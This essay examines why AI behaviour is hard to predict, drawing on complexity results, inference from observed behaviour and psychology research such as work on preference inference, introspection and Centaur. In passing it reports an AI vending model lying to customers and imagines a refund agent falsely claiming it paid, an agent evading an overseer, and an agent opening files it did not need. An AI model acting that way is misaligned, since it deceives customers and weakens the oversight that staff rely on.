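Questions about a model's behaviour on a finite set of prompts are decidable, which means that a program can always reach the answer, because a computer could in principle run the model on each prompt and then stop. Testing every prompt can still be impractical. A computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than $10^{27}$.

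A cleverer method might avoid testing prompts one by one. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied the limits of such methods for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They considered a version that reads a text and accepts or rejects it, and asked whether there is any text it accepts. This question is undecidable for an idealised mathematical form of the network. It becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length, or if the network calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. Even then, no known method is fast in every case, and for some of these networks the time required must grow exponentially in the worst case.

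After an update, a developer might want to know whether the new model always behaves like the old one. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that for a simplified kind of transformer, the memory needed to decide this can grow exponentially.

Prediction faces another difficulty when a network runs repeatedly, taking its own output as its next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026), Bournez, Cohen and Wurm studied such networks with at most four neurons in each layer. They asked whether any starting point in one region ever leads to a point in another, such as one that engineers have marked as unsafe. With a small limit on the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always fast. If the limit can be exponentially large, every method must sometimes take exponential time. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no method can answer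 it in every case.

The undecidability result assumes numbers of unlimited precision, which no real chip can store. But it is still a useful warning, because an agent that saves notes to files has a memory that can keep growing. If a shop stops its agent after twenty steps, the agent is much easier to check than if it can run indefinitely.

All these results concern the worst case. Großmann (2026) uses several of them in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* to argue against general guarantees of alignment, but accepts that particular systems and properties may be easy to check. Engineers have already proved useful properties of particular networks.

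### What past behaviour reveals about new situations

Evaluators can't test every input, so they watch a system in some situations and infer what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt calculated how much an observer can infer this way under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect and always chose the option with the highest expected utility under that model. The observer can see this utility and knows how often each result follows each choice in the familiar environment, and the agent's beliefs about those frequencies are correct. Their main result also assumes that the observer knows exactly what will change in the new environment.

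Even then, several causal models may fit everything the observer has seen but imply different choices once conditions change. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider every model that fits. They define a preference gap, Δ, as the expected utility of one option minus that of another in the agent's model. Utility ranges from 0 to 1, so Δ lies between −1 and 1. If Δ is positive in every model that fits, the observer knows that the agent will not choose the second option.

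Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 1 and 0 for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the familiar environment, 40 per cent of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Doctors plan to use the AI for people taking a second drug that always puts blood pressure in that range.

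For the 40 per cent already in the range, treatment 1 adds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the overall success rate. But nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond with their blood pressure changed. The AI's model might imply that treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. So

$$0.2 - 0.6 \le \Delta \le 0.2 + 0.6, \qquad\text{or}\qquad -0.4 \le \Delta \le 0.8.$$

The observations have narrowed the range from a width of 2 to 1.2. The range still includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

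The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let *p* be the share of familiar cases in which the new condition already held, and *g* the difference the first option made to the overall success rate in those cases. If the agent's choice does not affect the condition and the observer knows nothing else about the case, the bound is

$$g - (1-p) \le \Delta \le g + (1-p).$$

If 80 per cent of patients had been in the range, with the same success rates for each treatment, *g* would be 0.4 and Δ would lie between 0.2 and 0.6. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Since *g* cannot exceed *p*, such certainty is possible only if the new condition already held in more than half of the familiar cases.

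Weaker assumptions give wider bounds. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs differ slightly from the observed frequencies, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the range grew to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the range returns to its full width, whatever the data. Observing the agent in more environments or knowing more about the causes at work can narrow the range.

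The bounds allow for every causal model that fits the observed behaviour, however contrived. A forecaster who thinks some models more plausible than others can still give a useful probability, but her reasons must come partly from something else, such as knowledge of how the system works. This is a precise version of the earlier claim that a good record does not by itself justify predictions about new situations.

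### Whether prediction comes before alignment

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose values match people's own. The "prediction problem" is the problem of finding a way to tell whether running a system will lead to acceptable outcomes. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the prediction problem is more basic than alignment, because designers cannot know whether a system is aligned without knowing what outcomes it will work towards.

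Yudkowsky's chess example suggests the objection that someone who knows a system's goal doesn't need to predict its individual moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that designers must first find out the goal. If a goal is only a summary of what the system tends to do, stating it already requires predicting the system's behavior. If the system learned its goal in training, designers may be wrong about what it learned. For example, a robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to prefer red ground instead, and start painting the floor when someone gives it paint. Writing the goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no sign that developers of advanced AI will be able to do this soon.

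Their reply works if solving alignment includes knowing that the solution has worked. But developers might build an aligned system without being able to predict what it will do, just as the refund agent could be safe even if no one could know that it was.

They also suspect that the prediction problem is insoluble. They claim that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If designers had a simple method for predicting with certainty whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could run that method on itself and learn the results of its deliberation in advance. That would contradict their claim, so they conclude that no such method exists.

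Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the most serious objection to their own argument, which is that people often predict their own decisions with high probability, for instance that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They therefore concede that the argument rules out only predictions made with certainty, not probabilistic ones. They answer that when human survival is at stake, probabilistic predictions need provable margins of error, which nobody can yet supply for highly intelligent systems.

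They add that under the good regulator theorem, anything that controls a system must contain a model of it, so a successful controller might be as complex and dangerous as the AI. But a controller evidently does not have to match every detail of what it controls, since a thermostat is far simpler than the room whose temperature it controls.

Designers could also try to stop the AI from using the prediction method, though Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone knows how. Designers don't need to do this for outcomes that can be known for certain without knowing how the agent will reason. Because of the shop's $200 limit, for example, the agent can know that it will never pay $10,000 in one refund, even if it doesn't know what it would decide about any customer.

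### Users, other agents and long tasks

Designers can correctly predict what a model will do and still be wrong about how people will judge it. Großmann argues that AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. If the shop's agent regularly pays refunds on day 40, customers and staff may come to regard forty days as the fair limit. A forecast of how many refunds people would call wrongful would then fail, even if the agent behaved as predicted.

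Großmann also argues that individually aligned agents can form harmful groups. Much simpler programs have produced a similar effect. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million. One program set its price slightly below the other's, while the second set its price about 27 per cent above the first's, so each round of changes raised both prices. Each program was easy to predict by itself, but a forecaster had to know both rules to foresee the result.

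Long tasks are also hard to predict because small differences can grow. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with pinball. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so after twelve bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as the disks. Similarly, one different word in an early message may lead an AI agent to search for something else, open another file and end up with a different result.

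Even so, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, anyone can predict that the pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom. An agent that checks its work and corrects its mistakes may likewise reach the same result by many routes. Small differences grow over a long task and make its exact path impossible to predict, but the result may still be predictable if something corrects those differences.

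The table shows what each of these results rules out for the four kinds of prediction. "Nothing" means a result leaves that kind of prediction possible, though it may still be difficult.

| Result | A single output | A rate over many uses | The worst case over all inputs | Effects on the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that smarter agents are unpredictable | Predicting every choice without a machine's help | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
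| Rice's theorem | A method that works for every program | A method that works for every program | A method that works for every program | A method that works for every program |
| Size and difficulty of checking fixed networks | Nothing, since a machine can run the model | Nothing, since a sample gives an estimate | Testing every prompt; no known method is fast for all networks | Nothing |
| Bounds from observed behaviour | Certainty about many choices in new conditions | A guarantee that a rate will survive an unknown change | A guarantee from behaviour alone when conditions change in unknown ways | Certainty about effects that depend on those choices |
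| Self-prediction argument, if its premises hold | Certainty about what the agent will decide | Nothing | Certainty, unless something outside the agent sets the limit | Certainty, unless something outside the agent sets the limit |
| Changing users, interacting agents and long tasks | The exact path of a long task | Assuming that a measured rate will stay the same | Nothing, for a fixed model and fixed set of inputs | Detailed forecasts far ahead, unless something corrects small differences |

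## What is not known about human minds and how it affects AI design

Predicting what the refund agent will do partly means predicting what customers and staff will do, and nobody has a theory of people good enough for that. Psychologists have found many regularities in how people reason, value things and control themselves, but they disagree about what causes them.

Psychologists still disagree about whether willpower runs down with use and, if it doesn't, why people give in to temptation. In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported that people who had eaten radishes while resisting chocolate biscuits gave up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle. This suggested that willpower runs down, and many psychologists accepted the idea. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it with a different task on more than 2,000 people and found almost no effect.

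Theorists have a precise account of an ideal reasoner, who gives every statement a probability and always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. No real person or machine can meet this standard. For example, someone who hasn't done any division might reasonably be unsure whether 8,633 is prime, but the laws of probability require her to be certain that it isn't, because it equals 89 × 97. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave this kind of difficulty as one reason researchers had no satisfactory axioms for rational thinking with limited computing power, whether in a brain or a computer.

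There are partial theories. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people "satisfice", which means that they search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. A later approach, resource rationality, treats thinking as a cost. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) defines the best mental shortcut, $h^\star$, in essence as

$$h^\star = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\big),$$

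where $H_B$ is the set of shortcuts that a particular brain can carry out, *u* is the value of the result to the person, and the cost is mostly time. Suppose that reading ten reviews finds a shopper a kettle worth $4 more to her and takes time worth $1, while reading a hundred finds one worth $5 more and takes time worth $10. She should stop at ten.

A researcher who applies the formula to real people has to know which shortcuts their brains can carry out and how much effort each one takes. A researcher with enough freedom to choose these assumptions can make almost any behaviour look optimal. *Using Resource-Rational Analysis to Understand Cognitive Biases in Interactive Data Visualizations* (2020) explains that the theory reinterprets cognitive biases, which other psychologists count as errors, as the best available trade-offs. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) still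 lists several competing accounts, including Simon's and others in which people choose what information to take in.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed the "logical inductor", a model of a reasoner that is still working things out. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, compares it to a stock market in mathematical statements. The prices act as probabilities, and no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits from them. Over time the prices come to obey the laws of probability. But Critch and Krueger point out that the theory puts no upper limit on what such a reasoner can do, and gives no useful estimate of how much computation it needs for a particular task. A shop that gives its staff thirty seconds to check each large refund needs a similar estimate of how much thinking the check takes a person.

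These gaps in what is known about human minds matter to AI design because designers copy human faculties, build systems to do what people want, rely on people to judge and supervise those systems, and describe them in terms from human psychology.

### Copying the mind

A designer who copies a human faculty is copying a theory of it, and the theory may be wrong. For example, anyone who built an agent in 2005 with a store of willpower that ran down would have been copying Baumeister's theory, which may not describe anything that exists in people.

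Designers still borrow from theories of human thinking. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes Simon's ideas as a foundation for AI agents. On this view, an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given the information, time and resources it had, so an agent that issues a wrongful refund might not count as malfunctioning. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) formalises a theory of how people monitor their own thinking, for use in language models.

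A mistaken theory of the human mind can still lead to a useful program, because developers can test whether the program works. The danger is that they will use the program's resemblance to a human mind to predict behaviour nobody has tested, for instance by assuming that an agent with human-like self-monitoring will hesitate wherever a careful person would.

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues think the brain could help make AI safer, since people cope well with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. But they admit it is very hard to tell in advance which properties of the brain matter for safety. A detailed simulation of brain cells is probably many years away, and a simpler copy might leave out something crucial. A faithful copy would also reproduce human prejudice and aggression. They therefore recommend copying only the beneficial traits, which requires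 knowing what produces them.

Some human habits may not be worth copying even if the theory is right. *AI for Mathematics* (2023) points out that computers calculate very fast, don't get tired and don't have people's limits on working memory, so strategies that suit a human mathematician may hinder a machine.

### Working out what a person wants

To serve people's wishes, an AI system has to learn what they are. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's goals from her behaviour by searching for goals that would make the behaviour sensible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers at Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Travellers suit this method because most choose fairly sensible routes to places they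 want to reach.

It is much harder to infer what people want when they act against their own wishes. Critch and Krueger give the example of a law student who fails an exam. If she reads slowly and has a poor memory, she probably wanted to pass but couldn't. If she reads fast and remembers everything, she probably didn't care. An observer has to know her abilities before inferring what she wanted.

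In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a person's behaviour alone cannot reveal both what she wants and how she turns those wants into behaviour. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation. Her reward function, *R*, represents what she wants by giving each possible action a score. Her planner, *p*, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

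Suppose a woman eats cake every evening and tells her friends that she wants to diet. At least three pairs fit everything she does:

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | Nothing: every action scores 0 | She eats cake and talks about dieting whatever she wants |
| $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | Exactly what she does: eating cake and talking about dieting each score 1, and anything else scores 0 | She always takes the action with the highest score |
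| $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | The opposite of what she does: eating cake and talking about dieting each score −1, and anything else scores 0 | She always takes the action with the lowest score |

The explanation most people would prefer, that she wants to lose weight but gives in to the pleasure in front of her, fits no better than the others. A robot trying to help her would act very differently depending on which explanation it chose. If it infers that she wants nothing, it will leave her alone. If it infers that she wants whatever she does, it will bring more cake. If it infers that she wants the opposite of what she does, it will hide the cake and also discourage her from talking about diets.

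Watching her for longer would not help, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Several reward functions can also fit the choices of a perfectly rational person, but Rawat and Rust report a proof that watching such a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify her reward function, apart from a constant added to every score. No comparable method works when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is.

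When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could generate the explanation. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the woman's behaviour, and the pairs in the table need only a few more instructions than that, so they are among the simplest. Simplicity also can't distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which she wants to gain weight and her planning is perverse, because reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code.

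Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than those in the table, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A complete description of a human planner would need a huge number of details like this.

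Yet people judge one another's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone cannot supply. One might be that people who say they want to diet usually mean it. Language models can probably absorb many such assumptions from the judgements about what people really want that fill human writing. This would avoid the problem in practice but would not refute the result. Developers would still be choosing to trust those judgements, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

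Cruder assumptions can fail badly. A common one is that people sometimes choose or state the wrong preference at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses a standard model of this kind, among others. Suppose a machine assumes that the dieter has a one-in-ten chance each evening of picking the option she doesn't want. Each evening she picks cake then multiplies the odds that she prefers it by nine, and ten such evenings multiply them by about 3.5 billion. The machine becomes almost certain of the wrong answer because its model doesn't allow for a mistake that she makes every evening.

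*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends studying people on tasks where the researchers already know the goal. For example, they could pay a woman to win at chess and learn from her mistakes how she plans. That helps if she plans in much the same way elsewhere, but someone who plays chess well may still be bad at keeping to a diet.

A person may not have one consistent set of wishes to discover. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) mentions this possibility as one reason some AI safety researchers have taken up resource rationality. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the goals of people with limited reasoning ability, or on telling whether such people choose badly because they can't work out the best option or because their beliefs are irrational.

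Mistaken inferences can also hide manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and naively infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

### People as judges and users

Developers often train a model on human ratings. A rater might read two replies to an angry customer and choose the better one. If the developer asks why, she will usually give a reason, but it may not be the real one.

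*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all said no when asked whether it could have influenced them.

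Raters could make the same kind of mistake. If they prefer longer replies but sincerely say they chose the more accurate ones, training will reward length. A developer who believed the raters' explanations would predict a more accurate model but might get a more long-winded one. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, think such failures happen more often because much of the mind is inaccessible than because people try to block out unwelcome thoughts. Urging raters to be honest is therefore unlikely to help much.

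Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can be wrong about why they feel or do something, but thought people know what they feel, notice or plan better than observers do. According to *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, many critics of self-report forget this distinction. A rating is still good evidence that the rater liked a reply, even if her explanation is wrong.

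The evidence on people's explanations of their own behaviour is also mixed. *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) describes a polarised debate between Nisbett and Wilson and two defenders of verbal reports, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports studies in which people made choices, such as which home to rent, and then described their decision process more accurately than observers could. But the observers also did fairly well, and the people who chose may have relied on memories of earlier choices or on beliefs about what sort of person they are.

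*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* raises a problem for attempts to train people to introspect, since their reports may improve only because they get better at guessing. An accurate guess about what influenced a rater is as useful to a developer as true introspection. But guesses are most likely to be wrong when the influence is unexpected, which is when the developer most needs to know about it.

People also supervise AI systems. Suppose the kitchenware shop has an employee approve every refund above $200. The protection this gives depends on how carefully he reads the fortieth request of the day, and he may not know how carefully he does. Critch and Krueger want a theory of limited reasoning partly for this reason. To decide how much oversight a system needs, designers would like to know the least that the overseer will reliably notice and the most that the system can do to get past him.

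The employee will also change, and may stop checking recommendations after a hundred sensible ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for inferring preferences from imperfect behaviour assumed that people act in a fixed way over time. Computational models of human behaviour can help to predict changes in behaviour, even where no one can explain them.

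### Words borrowed from psychology

Researchers often describe models as believing, intending or deceiving, although philosophers and psychologists have no settled account of what these words mean even for people. Andon Labs, for example, described its vending-machine model as lying to customers. Lying usually means saying something one believes to be false in order to mislead.

Suppose a shop's AI agent tells a customer that it has sent her money when it hasn't. It may have misread the payment record, written the sentence that normally ends such conversations, or been trying to get rid of her. Clearer records would prevent the misreading, but they wouldn't stop an agent that wanted to get rid of customers. Whether designers say the agent "misread" or "wanted" something therefore affects what they predict it will do.

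Levine defends talk of goals and beliefs because it helps people describe and predict what agents do, but he thinks the terms need precise definitions. He compares two candidate definitions. Economists usually treat an agent as a utility maximiser, whose beliefs are probabilities and whose goals are given by a utility function. Some neuroscientists treat it as an active predictor, whose goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. For example, an agent that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

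Mathematicians can partly translate one account into the other, because the logarithm of the goal distribution acts as a utility function. But a utility maximiser seeks information only when it helps with something else, while an active predictor also values information for its own sake. An active predictor might open a customer's file to learn more about her even if none of its decisions depended on the contents.

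Levine also reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. If an observer knows an agent's goal, and the agent performs well under many different changes to its environment, the observer can work out a causal model of that environment from the agent's choices. This comes close to inferring the agent's beliefs from its behaviour. But the theorem doesn't show that the agent stores such a model, and it doesn't apply if the goal is unknown. For example, a drone that sets down a pizza on a busy road may have either a faulty map or a malicious goal.

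### A chip that engineers fully understood

Looking inside an agent might reveal its goals and beliefs when its behaviour fits more than one explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in poker. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think his are better. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above or below a half. But this works only if the observer knows which number in the program is that estimate, and nobody has labelled the equivalent parts of a brain.

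Many neuroscientists hope that more data will solve this problem. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this idea on the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers understand it completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. Jonas and Kording ran an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They then treated the results as if they were recordings from a brain.

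An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but each transistor does a small part of a basic operation, such as addition, that any program may need. A researcher who called one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be mistaken.

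A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the most recently drawn dot on the screen, much as some neurons respond to light. Jonas and Kording present five of these transistors, none of which directly helped set the brightness. Whole regions of the chip also showed rhythms like those of a brain, but these rhythms were only by-products of the chip's calculations.

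Other methods did better. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But when the chip ran *Pitfall*, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These were real discoveries, but no method revealed the chip's cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

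Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. They also used standard methods. Starting a game involves many operations at once, so disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single calculation. But the failure is hard to dismiss, because the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain in most respects. It has far fewer parts, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment.

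AI developers are in a similar position. They can record every activation in a model and switch off any part of it, but they could still find a unit that responds to refunds and be wrong about what it does. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are already known, which would also be a sensible way to test tools that translate a model's activations into text.

### Aircraft and birds

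Developers build current AI models without relying on theories of the mind, much as engineers built aeroplanes without a theory of how birds fly. Training works even if psychologists can't explain how people write, so gaps in psychology might seem not to matter.

This reply to worries about copying the mind is mostly right. The Wright brothers got the idea of twisting a wing to control a turn from watching birds, but they designed their wings from wind tunnel measurements, so a false theory of feathers would not have made their aeroplane crash. Similarly, mistakes in psychology don't get into a model's weights just because its units loosely resemble neurons, though they can still affect an agent when designers deliberately give it a human-like procedure.

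The comparison with aeroplanes doesn't help in working out what people want, since an aeroplane doesn't have to infer this from their behaviour. But people do have to operate aeroplanes, and the history of aviation suggests that designers need to understand how those people think. During the Second World War, pilots of American B-17 bombers sometimes retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. Knowing everything about lift would not have helped an engineer foresee those accidents. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat side by side, and proposed a wheel-shaped knob for the wheels and a wedge-shaped knob for the flaps.

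We borrow the word "lie" from human behaviour, as we borrowed "fly" from birds. Engineers can measure an aeroplane's height, speed and range without deciding whether it flies in the sense that a bird does, and a shop can count its AI agent's false statements without deciding whether they are lies. But to predict whether better records would stop the false statements, the shop has to know what causes them.

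## Using models of human thinking to predict people and machines

Psychologists have turned some of their theories into programs that predict behaviour, and designers can use these programs even where nobody agrees on what causes the behaviour. The kitchenware shop could use one to simulate customers and staff before any real person uses the refund agent. The shop could also run psychologists' experiments on the agent itself.

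### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a program that models the mind as separate modules that exchange information in fixed ways. ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University, has modules for vision, hand movements, memory and the current goal. Each module puts its results in a buffer that holds one item at a time. About every 50 milliseconds, the program runs one if-then rule that matches what is in the buffers. Anyone can pause the program, read the buffers and see which rule ran.

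A researcher can also test a module by itself. In a simple version of ACT-R's theory of memory, the activation *B* of a fact that someone used $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ seconds ago, and the time *T* she takes to recall it, are

$$B = \ln\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j^{-0.5}, \qquad T = Fe^{-B},$$

where *F* is a constant that researchers estimate from data. If she has used the fact only once, *T* is proportional to the square root of *t*. An employee who has read about a customer's earlier claim once should therefore take twice as long to recall it after four hours as after one.

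Each such model applies to a narrow range of situations. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) explains that a new kind of experiment typically requires new components, and that models from different areas are hard to compare because they use different formalisms. To simulate the employee who approves large refunds, someone would first have to find out what rules he follows and write them down.

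Engineers could build an AI agent from inspectable modules too. Many agents already keep their memory and tools outside the language model, where people can check them. But the model still makes most of the decisions, and its internal parts have no labels showing what they do.

### A complete model of the mind first

Some researchers think designers need a model of the whole mind before they build a general AI. An essay in The Conversation argues that building an artificial mind has to start with "a model of cognition". This now looks wrong as a claim about capability, since developers built today's models without such a model. Andy E. Williams of the Nobeah Foundation in Nairobi makes a related claim about safety.

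Williams's "human-centric functional modelling" describes the mind through functions that people can observe in their own thinking. *A Model for Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) lists units that turn signals into concepts, store and recall concepts, and detect patterns and sequences in them. Another function chooses which problem to solve and how. In this model, reasoning is a path from one concept to another through a "conceptual space". *AI Safety and General Collective Intelligence* treats an unsafe decision as a path that ends in too great a loss of well-being.

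In Williams's model, an agent answering the customer who writes on day 34 about her broken kettle would recall the refund rule, detect whether her message fits it and choose a reply. But Williams leaves it to others to specify how each function works, so the model does not predict whether the agent will judge her claim valid. He also wants to validate the functions through self-awareness, although Nisbett and Wilson found that people often cannot observe how they reach their judgements. He accepts that a general AI would make its own "non-deterministic choices", which designers could only try to guide with incentives and other outside measures.

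Williams later offered a proof in *Why AI Alignment Is Not Reliably Achievable Without a Functional Model* (2025) that no system can stay reliably aligned when it encounters new concepts unless it has a complete set of these functions. The proof assumes that lasting alignment requires a system to keep its reasoning coherent as it changes. Even if that is right, coherence is not enough, because an agent can pursue a harmful goal coherently. The framework might help researchers compare designs in a common vocabulary, but it doesn't let them predict what a system will do.

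### A language model trained on human choices

Centaur covers far more tasks than any hand-built model of human thinking, but contains no explicit theory of any of them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text and, during training, scored the model's predictions only where the person had responded. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained a set of added weights, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number.

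They used 90 per cent of the participants for training and kept the rest for testing. Their score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the choice the person actually made. A score of *L* corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$, which is easier to read:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialist psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
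| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar game with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur did better than the specialist models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the researchers compared them. Its advantage of seven percentage points per choice compounds, so over ten choices it gives the person's actual sequence more than three times the probability that a specialist model does.

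Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur had learned something specific to people. In four economic games, its accuracy was 64 per cent when predicting human players' choices, but only 35 per cent for an artificial player with matching statistics.

Simulating a customer is harder than the task these scores measure. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from all her real choices so far, whereas a simulated customer has to produce a whole conversation by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with a game that has two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A program that always predicts that the player will repeat her last choice will usually be right, because she rarely switches. But if the program plays the game itself, it will never switch,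 even after the odds swap.

When Centaur played alone, it adapted to the swap only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama predicted single choices less well but played more realistically. The comparison was with a simple learning program, not real players, so this result is only indirect evidence about people.

Namazova and colleagues did use human data for another slot-machine game, which psychologists designed to measure whether people explore more when they have more rounds left. People do, but Centaur did not reproduce that pattern, even though Binz and colleagues had reported that its average score in this game, 54.1, was statistically equivalent to the human average of 52.8.

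### Whether predicting choices explains them

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and so cannot become such a theory in its present form. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, call the underlying mistake the "ascription fallacy", which means concluding that a machine works like a person because it performs like one.

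They propose to grade models on three things. *S* is the weighted share of the mechanisms in a chosen psychological theory that the model really contains, *G* is the range of abilities it covers, and *M* is how closely its accuracy, errors and response times match people's. With their preferred weights, the formula for a model's plausibility simplifies to approximately

$$P \approx 0.5S + 0.25G + 0.25M.$$

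A model that contains none of the theory's mechanisms can therefore score no more than about 0.5, however well it predicts. This limit reflects their view that good predictions cannot make up for missing mechanisms. The grade also depends on which theory they choose, and psychologists disagree about which theory is right.

Da Pelo and colleagues also gave five general-purpose language models a description of one of Centaur's tasks, without training them on human choices. Some fitted people's decisions about as well as Centaur did. The comparison found no statistically significant difference, but it used only 300 decisions and could easily have missed a real one. They also estimated probabilities by repeating each question at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, which is a poor way to measure its uncertainty. Their objection to inferring mechanisms from predictions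 doesn't depend on this experiment.

Some critics suspected that Centaur was merely continuing patterns in people's earlier choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on eight smaller models that they had trained on the same data, by removing information from 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}},$$

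where *k* is the number of possible answers and *L* is the same score as before, so that *R* is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance. Without the instructions, *R* was still 0.84. When Oh and Gobet replaced what people had seen and been told with vague phrases such as "a shape", it fell to −0.12, and with only the earlier choices left it was −0.26. The models were therefore using the content of the experiments.

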